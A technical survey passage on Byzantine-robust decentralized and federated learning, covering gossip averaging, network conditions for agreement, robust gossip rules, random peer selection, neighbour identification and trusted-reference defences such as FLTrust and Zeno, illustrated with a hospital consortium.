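The usual name for averaging between neighbours is gossip. After each round of training, a participant moves its copy of the model part of the way towards its neighbours' copies. If xᵢ is participant i's copy, the step is

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ).

The sum covers every neighbour j, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, and η is the step size. For example, a hospital has the value 1 for some parameter, and its three neighbours have 2, 2 and 4. With weights of 1 and a step size of 0.25, its value becomes 2.25, the mean of all four values.

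If everyone is honest, each exchange across a link raises one copy by as much as it lowers the other, so the average over the network stays the same. The copies gradually converge to that average as long as some path connects every pair of participants. A hospital's influence takes at least three rounds to reach a participant three links away.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* that one Byzantine participant can exploit this to drive all the honest participants to any position. It doesn't need extreme values or many links. If it reports 7 in every round and ignores its neighbours, they drift towards 7 and pass the change on until the whole network agrees on 7.

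Each participant can apply a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to what its neighbours send. Whether this works depends on how the participants are linked.

### Which networks allow agreement

Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, determined exactly which network layouts make a simple version of the problem solvable. Each participant starts with one number. In every round it sends its current number to its neighbours and computes a new one from its own and those it receives. The honest participants must converge to a common value without ever leaving the range of their starting numbers. Up to f participants are Byzantine. They know everything about the others and can send different numbers to different neighbours.

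The network must meet three conditions:

- The number of participants, n, is greater than 3f.
- Every participant has incoming links from at least 2f + 1 others.
- Set aside any group of up to f participants, and choose any two separate groups, L and R, from the rest. At least one member of L or R must then have f + 1 or more incoming links from outside its own group, not counting links from those set aside.

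The third is the partition condition, which implies the first two. If n is at most 3f, one can divide the participants into three groups of at most f and set one group aside. Nobody in either remaining group can then have f + 1 links from outside their own group, because the other group has at most f participants. If a participant has only 2f incoming links, one can set aside f of the neighbours that link to it and let L be that participant alone. It then has only f links from outside L, and everyone in R has at most one link from L, which is also too few.

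To see why the partition condition is necessary, suppose it fails for some L and R. Everyone in L starts at 0, everyone in R starts at 1, and any remaining honest participants start somewhere in between. The participants set aside are Byzantine and send −1 to L and 2 to R. A member of L receives 0 from its own group, at most f values of −1, and at most f values from outside that may be above 0. If the low values are false, the lowest honest value is 0, so the member must not go below 0. If the high values are false, the highest honest value is 0, so it must not go above 0. It can't tell which values are false, so it has to stay at 0. For the same reason, everyone in R stays at 1. The next round begins like the first, so the two groups never agree.

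The condition is also sufficient. Vaidya and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean works on every network that satisfies it, provided each participant always keeps its own value in the average.

### Two groups of five

An apparently well-connected network can fail the partition condition. Suppose hospitals 1 to 5 are all linked to each other, as are hospitals 6 to 10, and each hospital also has one link to the other group (1 with 6, 2 with 7, and so on). The consortium wants to withstand one Byzantine member (f = 1), so it assumes that at least 90 per cent of the hospitals are honest. It has ten hospitals, more than the four required by the first condition, and each has five neighbours, more than the three required by the second.

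But the partition condition fails when L is the first group and R is the second, because it requires at least one member to have two links to the other group and no member has more than one. If the first group starts at 0 and the second at 1, hospital 1 receives four 0s and a single 1. It has to stay at 0 because the neighbour that sent the 1 might be Byzantine. The other nine hospitals have to keep their starting values for the same reason, so the two groups never agree, even if all ten hospitals are honest.

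In the second part of their work, Vaidya and colleagues gave an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. If up to f participants are removed and each of the others ignores up to f of its remaining incoming links, there must still be exactly one group from which information can reach everybody else, no matter which links are ignored. This group always has at least f + 1 members. In the example, each hospital might ignore its link to the other group, which leaves two groups with no connection between them.

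Adding one link, say from hospital 1 to hospital 7, isn't enough, because hospital 1 may be the Byzantine one. Adding a second link from hospital 3 to hospital 9 solves the problem. Hospital 1 now receives two 1s and can't dismiss both as coming from a single attacker. Under the trimmed mean, hospitals 1 and 3 both move from 0 to 0.2 in the first round. In the second round, their new values help move hospital 2, which has only one link across, to 0.1.

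Vaidya and colleagues describe a core network, in which 2f + 1 participants are linked to each other and to everyone else. For ten hospitals and f = 1, three hospitals form the core and the other seven are linked only to those three. This layout satisfies the partition condition with 24 links instead of the original 25, although most hospitals have three neighbours instead of five. The core hospitals act much like a server, but the others don't have to trust any particular one of them.

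### What the theorem doesn't cover

The result applies to methods without memory. A participant's new value can depend only on its current value and the latest messages, and it must lie within the range of the current honest values. Methods that remember or relay earlier messages can do better. Vaidya and colleagues note that, without these restrictions, a connectivity above 2f is enough for a network with two-way links, meaning that splitting the network requires removing more than 2f participants. As before, n must exceed 3f.

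The two-group network has a connectivity of five, so with relaying it could withstand two Byzantine hospitals, although it can't withstand even one without memory. For example, hospital 7 can send its model to hospital 1 by five routes that share no intermediate hospital:

- through hospital 2
- through hospital 6
- through hospitals 8 and 3
- through hospitals 9 and 4
- through hospitals 10 and 5

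Two Byzantine hospitals can corrupt at most two of the five copies, so hospital 1 accepts the version that arrives at least three times. The disadvantage is the traffic, since delivering this one model takes 13 transmissions and every hospital needs the models of the four hospitals it has no link to. Hospitals also have to know the network's layout to choose the routes.

The theorem also assumes that messages arrive on time. If they can take arbitrarily long, a participant can't wait for all its neighbours, because a Byzantine one may never reply. It must continue without the f slowest, which may all be honest. Vaidya and colleagues found that n must then exceed 5f and that each participant needs at least 3f + 1 incoming links. Ten hospitals could therefore withstand only one Byzantine member, even if every pair were linked.

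For a whole model, staying within the honest range means convex validity, which requires the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest members' models. This is slightly harder to achieve without a server than with one. If the model has d parameters and f of the n members are Byzantine, n must be at least (d + 2)f + 1. Ten hospitals could therefore withstand one Byzantine member only if the model had at most seven parameters.

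### Robust gossip

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, therefore set a more modest goal. An exchange must reduce the average squared distance between the honest participants' copies and the honest mean. This goal doesn't become harder to meet as the model grows.

In this method, each participant applies a robust rule to the differences between its own copy of the model and its neighbours' copies, then takes a small step. It doesn't replace its copy with a robust average of its neighbours' copies, because in a sparse network a participant's neighbours may not be typical of the whole. If all of one hospital's neighbours treat only adults, their average contains no information about children elsewhere in the network. Small steps along the differences let that information spread gradually.

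Under the practical rule, CS₊, each participant ranks its neighbours by distance, finds the 2b-th largest distance, and shortens every longer difference to that length. Here b is the greatest total weight of the links between any one honest participant and its Byzantine neighbours. If every link has a weight of 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest participant has.

Suppose b = 1 and a hospital at 0 has neighbours at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 100. The cut-off is the second-largest distance, 0.5, so the neighbour at 100 is treated as if it were at 0.5. The differences add up to 1.6, and with a step size of 0.1 the hospital moves to 0.16. Without the rule it would have moved to 10.11. A single attacker can't raise the cut-off above the largest honest distance, because at least one of the two most distant neighbours must be honest.

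Participants still have to choose b in advance, just as a server has to choose f̂, and they must agree on weights for the links. One common formula gives a link less weight if either of its ends has many neighbours. A Byzantine participant can lie about how many neighbours it has, but Gaucher and colleagues note that this can't raise the weight of its link to an honest participant with k neighbours above 1/(k + 1).

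### Algebraic connectivity

How much Byzantine influence robust gossip can withstand depends on the algebraic connectivity, μ₂, of the network formed by the honest participants and the links between them. μ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, which has a row and a column for each honest participant. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of that participant's links within this network. The entry for two linked participants is minus the weight of their link, and all other entries are zero. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero. μ₂ is also zero if the network is in separate pieces, and it is low if only a few links hold the network together.

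Without attackers, the speed of gossip depends largely on μ₂. Each round multiplies the participants' distance from the average by at most 1 − ημ₂, provided that η is at most one divided by the largest eigenvalue. Ten participants who are all linked to each other can reach full agreement in one round. In a ring of ten, where each participant has two neighbours, it can take 46 rounds to reduce the distance to 1 per cent of its initial value. It can take about a hundred rounds if the ten form two fully linked groups of five with only one link between them.

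Gaucher and colleagues proved that a guarantee based on μ₂ and b is possible only if

2b < μ₂.

They proved that, for CS₊, an exchange brings the honest participants closer to their mean if 4b < μ₂. The table shows what both conditions mean for ten honest participants, plus their Byzantine neighbours, when every link has a weight of 1.

| How the ten are linked | Links | μ₂ | Byzantine neighbours each under the theoretical limit | Byzantine neighbours each with CS₊ |
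|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 45 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Core of three, linked to everyone | 24 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two groups of five, one link across per member | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 10 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of five, one link in total | 21 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The last network has more than twice as many links as the ring but a lower μ₂, because all information between the two groups has to pass through one link.

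If every pair of participants is linked, μ₂ equals the number of honest participants and b equals the number of Byzantine ones. Under the theoretical limit, honest participants must then outnumber Byzantine ones by more than two to one, which is the familiar requirement that f be below n/3. CS₊ needs more than four to one, so f must be below n/5. In a network of ten hospitals, the theoretical limit allows at most three Byzantine members, and CS₊ allows at most one.

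In larger networks, CS₊ improves considerably on earlier rules. The guarantee of one earlier rule, IOS, weakens as the number of honest participants grows. With 100 honest participants, all linked to each other, IOS's guarantee covers one Byzantine participant and CS₊'s covers 24, while the theoretical limit is 49. Gaucher and colleagues also found a rule that reaches the theoretical limit, but it requires participants to know who is Byzantine. Whether a practical rule can reach that limit is an open question.

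The guarantee for CS₊ covers a single exchange. If ten honest participants are all linked and each has one Byzantine neighbour, an exchange reduces their average squared distance from the honest mean to at most 40 per cent of what it was. Further exchanges bring them closer to each other, but the Byzantine neighbours can shift the average slightly each time. By the time the participants agree, the proof only limits the squared shift to 4.4 times the original variance, so the result could be worse than not communicating. With 100 honest participants, the same formula gives a limit of 0.17 times the variance.

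### Why the limit is 2b

The proof adds another fully linked group of five to the two-group example, and each of its members has one link to each of the other groups. One of the three groups is Byzantine, but the honest participants don't know which. Each honest participant has five honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, so b is 1. The honest participants form the original two-group network, so μ₂ is 2, which equals 2b.

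Suppose the first group holds 0, the second reports 0 and the third reports 1. If the third group is Byzantine, the honest participants already agree, and any change would move them away from their mean, so the first group has to stay at 0. But it would receive the same messages if the second group were Byzantine, so it has to stay at 0 then too.

Now suppose that the first two groups are honest and hold 0 and 1. The Byzantine group reports 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Each honest group then sees one other group agree with it and one disagree, so both keep their values instead of moving toward their mean of 0.5.

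More honest neighbours wouldn't help. If each group had 100 members, every honest participant would have 100 honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour, but μ₂ would still be 2, because the links between the two honest groups still wouldn't outnumber the links to the attackers.

This network is a particularly hard case, since a third of its participants are Byzantine. The limit is a worst case over all networks with the same μ₂ and b, so a method may still work on some networks where 2b is at least μ₂. For example, suppose one of the three core hospitals in the ten-hospital core network is Byzantine. The honest part then has a μ₂ of 2 and b is 1, so the limit rules out a guarantee based on these two numbers. But by Vaidya and colleagues' theorem, the nine honest hospitals can still agree on each parameter separately, although the value may not be close to their mean. Gaucher and colleagues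 expect other measures of a network's layout might give better guarantees for particular networks.

A consortium can't calculate μ₂ for the honest part of its network without knowing which members are honest. If two groups of five hospitals have only one link between them and a hospital at either end of it is Byzantine, the honest members form two disconnected groups and μ₂ is zero. To be safe, the consortium would have to calculate μ₂ for every possible set of Byzantine members and use the lowest result. This is easy with ten members, two of them Byzantine, because there are only 45 possible pairs.

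### An attack on the weakest division

Gaucher and colleagues also used the Laplacian matrix to design an attack. An eigenvector belonging to μ₂ assigns a number to each honest participant, and the signs of these numbers divide the network roughly where its connections are weakest. In the example with one link between two groups, one group gets positive numbers and the other negative. The attackers send each honest neighbour a copy of that neighbour's own model, shifted in one direction on one side of the division and in the opposite direction on the other. The honest participants then have to undo the damage through the network's weakest links.

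An older attack, Dissensus, pushes every honest participant away from its neighbours. This creates the most disagreement in the next exchange. Neighbours in the same group quickly correct each other, so much of that disagreement disappears within a few rounds, while disagreement between the two groups lasts longer.

In the main test, 26 honest participants in two groups of 13 trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Each was linked to the other 12 in its group and to eight in the other group, which gives a μ₂ of 16. Gaucher and colleagues varied the number of Byzantine neighbours per honest participant from 1 to 11. CS₊ has a theoretical guarantee for up to three such neighbours, and no method can have one for eight or more.

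The new attack did more damage than Dissensus or A Little Is Enough to three other defences: IOS, an older clipping rule, and a rule that discards the b most distant neighbours. CS₊ was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues report that the methods failed in an order that matched their theory, and that connectivity seemed to be the main limit on robustness in this fairly easy task. The evidence is limited because they ran each training experiment only once. On CIFAR-10, attacks that changed the training error didn't always change test accuracy.

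The attackers in these tests knew the honest participants' models and the whole layout of the network. In a consortium, members may well know the layout, but attackers would find it harder to learn the models of participants they had no link to.

### Changing neighbours at random

Attackers can plan around a fixed layout but not one that changes unpredictably in every round. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) proposed RPEL in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*. In every round, each participant picks s others at random, downloads their current models and combines them with its own using a robust rule. In the paper's tests, this rule was nearest neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Participants never accept models they didn't request, because attackers could otherwise send false models to everybody in every round.

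Each participant needs an honest majority in every draw, counting its own model. The odds follow the same formula as when a server draws participants, but there are many more draws because every honest participant makes one each round. El Mrini and colleagues simulate the draws to find the largest number of Byzantine participants that any honest one is likely to draw. They choose an s for which this number is less than half of s + 1.

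In large networks, participants need far fewer downloads if they draw new peers at random each round than if they keep fixed neighbours. In a simulation with 100,000 participants, 10 per cent of them Byzantine, 30 downloads each per round were enough to give every honest participant an honest majority in all 200 rounds. By direct calculation, the chance that at least one honest participant would lack a majority in some round is about 1 in 15. El Mrini and colleagues estimate that a fixed network would need more than 20,000 neighbours per participant for a comparable guarantee. At this scale they simulated only the draws, not the training.

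They did train models in groups of 20 to 100:

| Task | Participants | Byzantine | Downloads per round (s) | Most Byzantine models in one draw | Their share, counting the participant's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 10 | 15 | 7 | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 43% |

Accuracy on the digits was very high under all three attacks tested. On CIFAR-10 it was close to 75 per cent, and it was no better when every participant downloaded all 19 other models. Random draws therefore cut traffic by about two-thirds without lowering accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 test, each honest participant had a 2 per cent chance per round of drawing all three attackers. Over 2,000 rounds, the 17 honest participants would have made about 700 such draws.

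The proof is much more restrictive than the experiments. It requires the robust rule's κ to be below one-sixth. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), so fewer than one in eight of the models in a draw may be Byzantine. None of the three tests meets this condition. A group of ten could rely on the proof only if it had at most one Byzantine member and almost everyone downloaded from almost everyone else.

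El Mrini and colleagues also compared RPEL with CS₊ and two other rules on fixed networks with the same amount of traffic. RPEL was more robust, especially when participants had few neighbours, and the worst model among honest participants was also better. But they built the fixed networks at random without checking that the honest participants were connected well enough to each other for the other rules' guarantees to hold, so the comparison doesn't show how RPEL would perform against a carefully designed fixed network.

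The method also assumes that every participant can contact every other equally easily. This is realistic for computers in one company. Between organisations, a network may be sparse because some members have no contract with each other or are not legally allowed to exchange models, and then they can't choose neighbours at random. If ten hospitals can all contact each other, they can link every pair. Random draws would save some traffic, because each hospital would have to download only four models per round instead of nine to be sure of an honest majority against two attackers.

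### Identifying Byzantine neighbours

Even with robust rules, some error remains no matter how long training lasts. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this error by finding the Byzantine neighbours and cutting the links from them.

Participants first train with an existing robust rule until their models are similar. Each then randomly splits data it has set aside into two halves, calculates a gradient from each half and sends both gradients to its neighbours. Every participant computes a robust average of its neighbours' first gradients. For each neighbour, it subtracts this average from both gradients and takes the dot product of the two differences. This score is positive if the differences point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite directions.

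An honest neighbour's deviations are random and independent, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. A neighbour that trains on false data deviates in the same direction both times, so its score is large and positive. The method uses the negative scores to estimate the number of false alarms. If six neighbours score above 5 and one scores below −5, about one of the six high scores probably belongs to an honest neighbour, because honest scores are symmetric. The method chooses the lowest cut-off at which the estimated share of false alarms is no more than a set level, which was 20 per cent in the tests.

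After cutting the links, the participants continue with ordinary weighted averaging. Zhang, Qian and colleagues proved that if the honest participants have found all their Byzantine neighbours and still form a connected network, training converges about as fast as it would without attackers, and no error remains.

The method was tested with 150 participants, 20 per cent of them Byzantine. Each pair had an even chance of being linked, so a typical participant had about 75 neighbours. The table shows the accuracy of the honest participants' average model on handwritten digits under two attacks. It covers three robust rules, each used alone and with identification. UBAR uses only neighbours whose models are similar to the participant's own and perform well on its data. IOS repeatedly discards outliers, and BALANCE gives less weight to distant models as training continues.

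| Attack | Rule | Rule alone | With identification | Share of cut neighbours that were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradients | UBAR | 93.3 | 97.4 | 16.8% |
| Noisy gradients | IOS | 76.3 | 96.9 | 18.7% |
| Noisy gradients | BALANCE | 97.3 | 97.3 | 16.6% |
| Inner product manipulation | UBAR | 93.0 | 97.6 | 21.7% |
| Inner product manipulation | IOS | 10.9 | 97.4 | 11.3% |
| Inner product manipulation | BALANCE | 97.2 | 97.3 | 16.8% |

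Participants identified all their Byzantine neighbours in these tests. Accuracy improved greatly where the original rule had failed, but BALANCE gained almost nothing because it was already accurate. In a third attack, which replaced the training data with noisy images, identification raised BALANCE's accuracy from 86.5 to 97.1 per cent. With IOS, 40 per cent of the neighbours that participants cut off under that attack were honest.

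Such mistakes do little harm to a participant with 75 neighbours, but they matter in a small consortium. Suppose a hospital has five neighbours, all honest, and their scores are independent. With only five scores, the 20 per cent level allows no negative score beyond the cut-off, so the hospital drops every neighbour whose positive score is larger in size than any negative score. It has an even chance of dropping at least one neighbour, and on average it loses about one of the five. The proof doesn't rule this out, since it applies only to sufficiently large networks. Where a participant has few Byzantine neighbours, the proof limits false alarms to 2(log m)³ for m participants. For 150 participants this limit is about 250, which is more than the number of participants.

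The method also depends on all honest participants drawing their data from the same distribution. A children's hospital among hospitals for adults would deviate in the same direction with both halves of its data, as an attacker would, and its neighbours would probably cut it off.

The participants run the check only once and have no robust rule afterwards. An attacker that behaved honestly until the check ended could then control its neighbours' averages as easily as in ordinary gossip. The attackers in the tests didn't wait, but accuracy still fell substantially in some settings where participants missed some Byzantine neighbours.

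## Trusted reference data in place of a majority

Robust rules, with or without a server, compare updates only with one another, so they cannot give a guarantee once half the updates are false. A small set of X-rays with reliable diagnoses gives the server an outside standard for judging updates, so it can favour those from honest hospitals even when these hospitals are outnumbered.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant develop this idea into a general theory. They study datasets of which only a share α is genuine, possibly well below half. No method can guarantee a single correct answer from such data, but it is often possible to produce a short list that contains at least one accurate answer. The list is short because each plausible answer must have about as much data supporting it as the correct one does, and if a fifth of the data is genuine, there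 is room for only about five groups of that size. A little verified data is then enough to identify the right answer, and the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Charikar and colleagues call this combination semi-verified learning.

Choosing between models takes much less data than training one. If one model diagnoses 90 per cent of X-rays correctly, another diagnoses 60 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, a test on 100 X-rays will almost certainly identify the better one. If the figures are 80 and 70 per cent, the worse model will do at least as well about 6 per cent of the time. A small reference set is therefore good for detecting sabotage but less reliable for slight damage.

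### FLTrust

The best-known method of this kind comes from Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*. The server collects about 100 clean examples and, in every round, trains the current model on them as if it were a participant. This gives a reference update, g₀. The server then processes each participant's update gᵢ in four steps:

1. It calculates the cosine similarity between gᵢ and g₀, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
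2. It uses the similarity as a trust score, but replaces negative scores with zero.
3. It rescales gᵢ to the same length as g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the model has two parameters, the reference update is (1, 0), and seven of ten hospitals are Byzantine.

| Sender | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
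| First honest hospital | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Second honest hospital | (4, −3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Third honest hospital | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Five Byzantine hospitals, each | (−50, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Two Byzantine hospitals, each | (30, 40) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The weighted average is (0.79, 0.25). The three honest hospitals alone would have produced (0.88, 0), so it is slightly off but points in roughly the right direction. The plain mean is (−17.7, 8) and the median is (−23, 0), and both move the first parameter the wrong way.

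The two attackers who sent (30, 40) did more harm than the five who sent (−50, 0), because their update pointed partly in the same direction as the reference update. If all seven had sent (30, 40), the result would have been (0.71, 0.49). Attackers can't make the result point against the reference update, however many of them there are, but they can push it sideways.

Cao and colleagues tested what each step contributes on handwritten digits. When they kept the negative scores, the model's error rate rose from 5 to 28 per cent without any attack and to at least 90 per cent under every attack. Without rescaling, the error rate reached 94 per cent under an attack that enlarged the false updates. A model trained on the 100 reference images alone had an error rate of 21 per cent, so the server still needed the participants.

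In a test on medical images, 40 participants, eight of them Byzantine, trained a model to classify colorectal tissue. With the plain mean and no attack, the error rate was 10 per cent. An attack designed against the median and the trimmed mean raised it to 44 per cent under the median and 55 per cent under the trimmed mean, but only to 13 per cent under FLTrust. An attack designed against FLTrust, by an attacker who knew the reference update, also produced an error rate of 13 per cent.

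FLTrust didn't always withstand a dishonest majority. On CIFAR-10, with up to 60 per cent of participants Byzantine, it was about as accurate under the attack designed to defeat it as simple averaging was without an attack. On data from smartphone sensors, this held only up to 40 per cent.

A theorem by Cao and colleagues holds for any number of attackers, but its error bound grows roughly with √(d/N), where d is the number of parameters and N the number of reference examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, the factor is 100. The bound doesn't fall as more honest participants join, so the only evidence that these participants improve the model comes from the experiments. The theorem also assumes that everyone's data, including the server's, come from the same distribution.

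### Testing updates on the reference data

The server can also apply each update to the model and measure what happens. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, did this two years before FLTrust. If E(w) is the error of model w on the server's examples, γ is the step size and u is a participant's gradient, the score is

E(w) − E(w − γu) − ρ‖u‖².

The first two terms measure how much the update reduces the error. The last term, weighted by a small constant ρ, penalises large updates because they do more damage if they are false. The server discards the f̂ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

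Zeno needs only one honest participant, provided that f̂ is at least as large as f, the true number of Byzantine ones. But caution is expensive here too. One term in the proof's error limit is proportional to

(f̂ − f + 1)(n − f) / (n − f̂)².

For ten hospitals, five of them Byzantine, this is 0.2 if f̂ is 5 and 25 if f̂ is 9. The proof for participants with different data also assumes that the server holds the entire training dataset. That may suit a company that distributes its own data among volunteers' computers, but hospitals adopt federated learning to avoid putting all their data on one server.

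*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to choose f̂. The server measures the error, or loss, of every participant's model on its trusted data and sorts the models into two groups. It starts with the lowest and highest losses as the centres of the groups, assigns each model to the nearer centre, and adjusts the centres until the groups stop changing. It then averages the models in the low-loss group.

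They tested this with ten participants, five of them malicious, which is just more than any rule without outside data is guaranteed to withstand. The attacks began in round 15 of 50, and the table shows average accuracy from then on. In label flipping, attackers train on false labels, and in sign flipping, they reverse their updates.

| Data | Attack | Median | Krum | MultiKrum | Loss-based groups |
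|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 66.4 | 60.3 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flipping | 33.2 | 60.2 | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sign flipping | 2.3 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 14.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| Handwritten digits | None | 98.4 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Handwritten digits | Label flipping | 41.3 | 48.7 | 49.8 | 98.4 |
| Handwritten digits | Sign flipping | 10.0 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
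| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 12.6 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

Loss-based grouping kept nearly all its accuracy throughout. MultiKrum, which was given the number of attackers, did as well in most rows without any trusted data, because most of these attacks don't make false updates resemble each other. Label flipping on digits does make them resemble each other, and there accuracy was 98 per cent with the reference data and 50 per cent without it.

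Kritharakis and colleagues say that the method needs only two honest parties, the server and one participant. Their argument is simplest if the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the reference data. That loss can't exceed the honest models' average on the same data. If the loss on the reference data is always within δ of the true loss, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above the honest average. This reasoning doesn't directly cover averaging a whole group of models, and every test had five honest participants.

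The tests were favourable to the method in other ways. All participants drew their data from the same distribution. On CIFAR-10 the server had 5,000 trusted images, as many as each participant, so a hospital consortium would need a reference set the size of a member's archive to match it. The attackers also acted independently. If they colluded, one could submit a model with a very high loss so that the others were grouped with the honest models. Suppose five honest models have a loss of 0.3, four false ones 1.5, and a fifth false one 1,000. The method puts the model with the loss of 1,000 in a group by itself and averages the other nine.

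### Using clean data only where updates disagree

FLTrust and Zeno use the reference data to judge whole updates. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the data to fill in the parts of the result on which the participants disagree. Suppose three honest hospitals send (1, 2) and seven Byzantine ones send (−9, 2). The server accepts 2 for the second parameter, because all ten agree on it, and calculates the first from its own X-rays.

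The method works because attackers can't move a mean far without also raising the variance. If an honest share α of the participants send 0 and the others send s, the mean is wrong by (1 − α)s and the variance is α(1 − α)s². The squared error is therefore (1 − α)/α times the variance, or about 2.3 times if three of ten hospitals are honest. When the variance is small, the error is small too, even if most participants are Byzantine.

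In practice, updates may disagree along directions that combine many parameters. The server finds the directions in which the updates vary most. If the variance exceeds a threshold in at least p directions, the server removes some of the updates that lie furthest out in those directions and checks again. Once the variance exceeds the threshold in fewer than p directions, the server uses its own gradient for the p directions with the most variance and the mean of the remaining updates for all others.

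Let N be the number of clean examples, s the number of examples that each participant has, and σ² a limit on how much the gradients from single examples vary in any direction. Liu, Huang and colleagues proved that the expected error of the combined gradient is at most a constant times

(σ/√α) × (1/√N + 1/√s).

This applies if the Byzantine participants are selected at random. If attackers can choose whom to corrupt after seeing the honest updates, 1/√s becomes 1/√(αs). In general, no method can improve on these results by more than a constant factor.

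The smaller dataset matters most. With 100 clean examples and 10,000 per participant, the second bracket is 0.11. Quadrupling the clean examples lowers it to 0.06, while quadrupling every participant's data lowers it only to 0.105. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, whereas the error of methods such as Zeno grows with the square root of that number.

But the formula holds only if the number of participants grows in proportion to d/α. For a model with a million parameters and 30 per cent honest participants, that means millions of participants. With ten hospitals, the threshold for suspicious variance has to be about 670,000 times higher, which makes the participants' part of the error limit about 800 times larger. The proof also requires p to be greater than 8/α, so p must be at least 27 here. Ten updates can differ in at most nine independent directions, so the repeated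 filtering would never remove anyone, and the server would use its own X-rays wherever their updates differed. Finally, the proof assumes that the server and all participants draw from one distribution, so it gives little assurance for ten hospitals with different patients.

The experiments used 500 participants, 400 of them Byzantine, and 50 clean examples. On artificial data, the method did about as well as Zeno with 20 parameters and clearly better with 100. It also did better than Zeno on handwritten digits, even though the network had about 25,000 parameters, far more than the theory supports for 500 participants, and p was set to 5 instead of more than 40. However, the attackers only sent noise or reversed their updates.

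Earlier methods based on short lists left a substantial error no matter how much data they had. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) proved that a longer list can contain an answer within any chosen distance ε of the truth, and that its length needn't depend on the number of parameters. Trusted examples can then be used to select that answer, and the number needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters either. By their formula, halving ε requires about 16 times as many trusted examples. The result covers only data with a normal distribution of known shape, and the amount of untrusted data required grows exponentially with the length of the list, so it is not yet a practical defence.

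### Who supplies the reference data

Cao and colleagues suggest that a company ask its employees to produce the reference examples, as Google did for its keyboard. Anyone can label handwritten digits, but labelled X-rays require patients and radiologists, so the obvious source is one of the participating hospitals.

The consortium then depends on that hospital alone. If each of ten hospitals independently has a 10 per cent chance of being Byzantine, there is a 0.16 per cent chance of losing the honest majority but a 10 per cent chance that the hospital supplying the reference data is Byzantine. Reference data from a randomly chosen member are therefore much worse protection than a majority. They are better only if their source is more reliable than the majority, for instance because outside radiologists have checked every image or because one company or supplier controls half the members.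 Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the reference data.

If each of the ten hospitals contributes ten X-rays instead, the server again relies on an honest majority, because six Byzantine hospitals could supply 60 false X-rays out of 100. A hospital can avoid this problem by testing the others' updates on its own X-rays, but that gives the server no common standard.

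### Whether the reference data represent everyone

Suppose again that nine hospitals treat adults and send 1, while a children's hospital sends −3. If the server has only adult X-rays, its reference update is positive, and FLTrust gives the children's hospital a trust score of zero. Centred clipping would have left it some influence. Choosing the server's X-rays at random from all patients may not solve the problem. If 2 per cent of patients are children, a random sample of 100 X-rays has a 13 per cent chance of containing none from children.

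Cao and colleagues measured the effect of unrepresentative reference data by drawing a growing share of the 100 images from a single class. The table shows FLTrust's error rate, in per cent, without an attack and under the attack designed against it, with 20 per cent Byzantine participants.

| Share of reference images from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | Tissue images, no attack | Tissue images, attack |
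|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as other classes | 18 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 40% | 18 | 27 | 11 | 14 |
| 60% | 21 | 68 | 13 | 89 |
| 80% | 90 | 90 | 13 | 89 |

A moderate bias in the reference data did little harm. At a bias of 60 per cent, the models still worked almost normally without an attack, but an attack by a fifth of the participants ruined the tissue model. A consortium that tested its reference data only in the absence of an attack would not have noticed this weakness.

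Most other methods assume that all participants' data follow the same distribution. *FLOD*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, assumes this even when the participants are banks or medical centres. It combines reference data with encryption so that neither of two servers can read the updates.

### What attackers know and what the data can't show

An attacker who knows the reference data can look for an update that scores well on them but does harm elsewhere. Zeno's server draws its examples only after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor their updates to the exact sample. Liu, Huang and colleagues assume that attackers know the algorithm and all the honest updates but not the clean data. The last assumption is plausible for X-rays that the server keeps secret, but not for a public dataset or for images that a Byzantine member supplied.

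Secrecy doesn't help the server detect a backdoor, because clean X-rays don't carry the trigger. Kritharakis and colleagues did not test backdoors.

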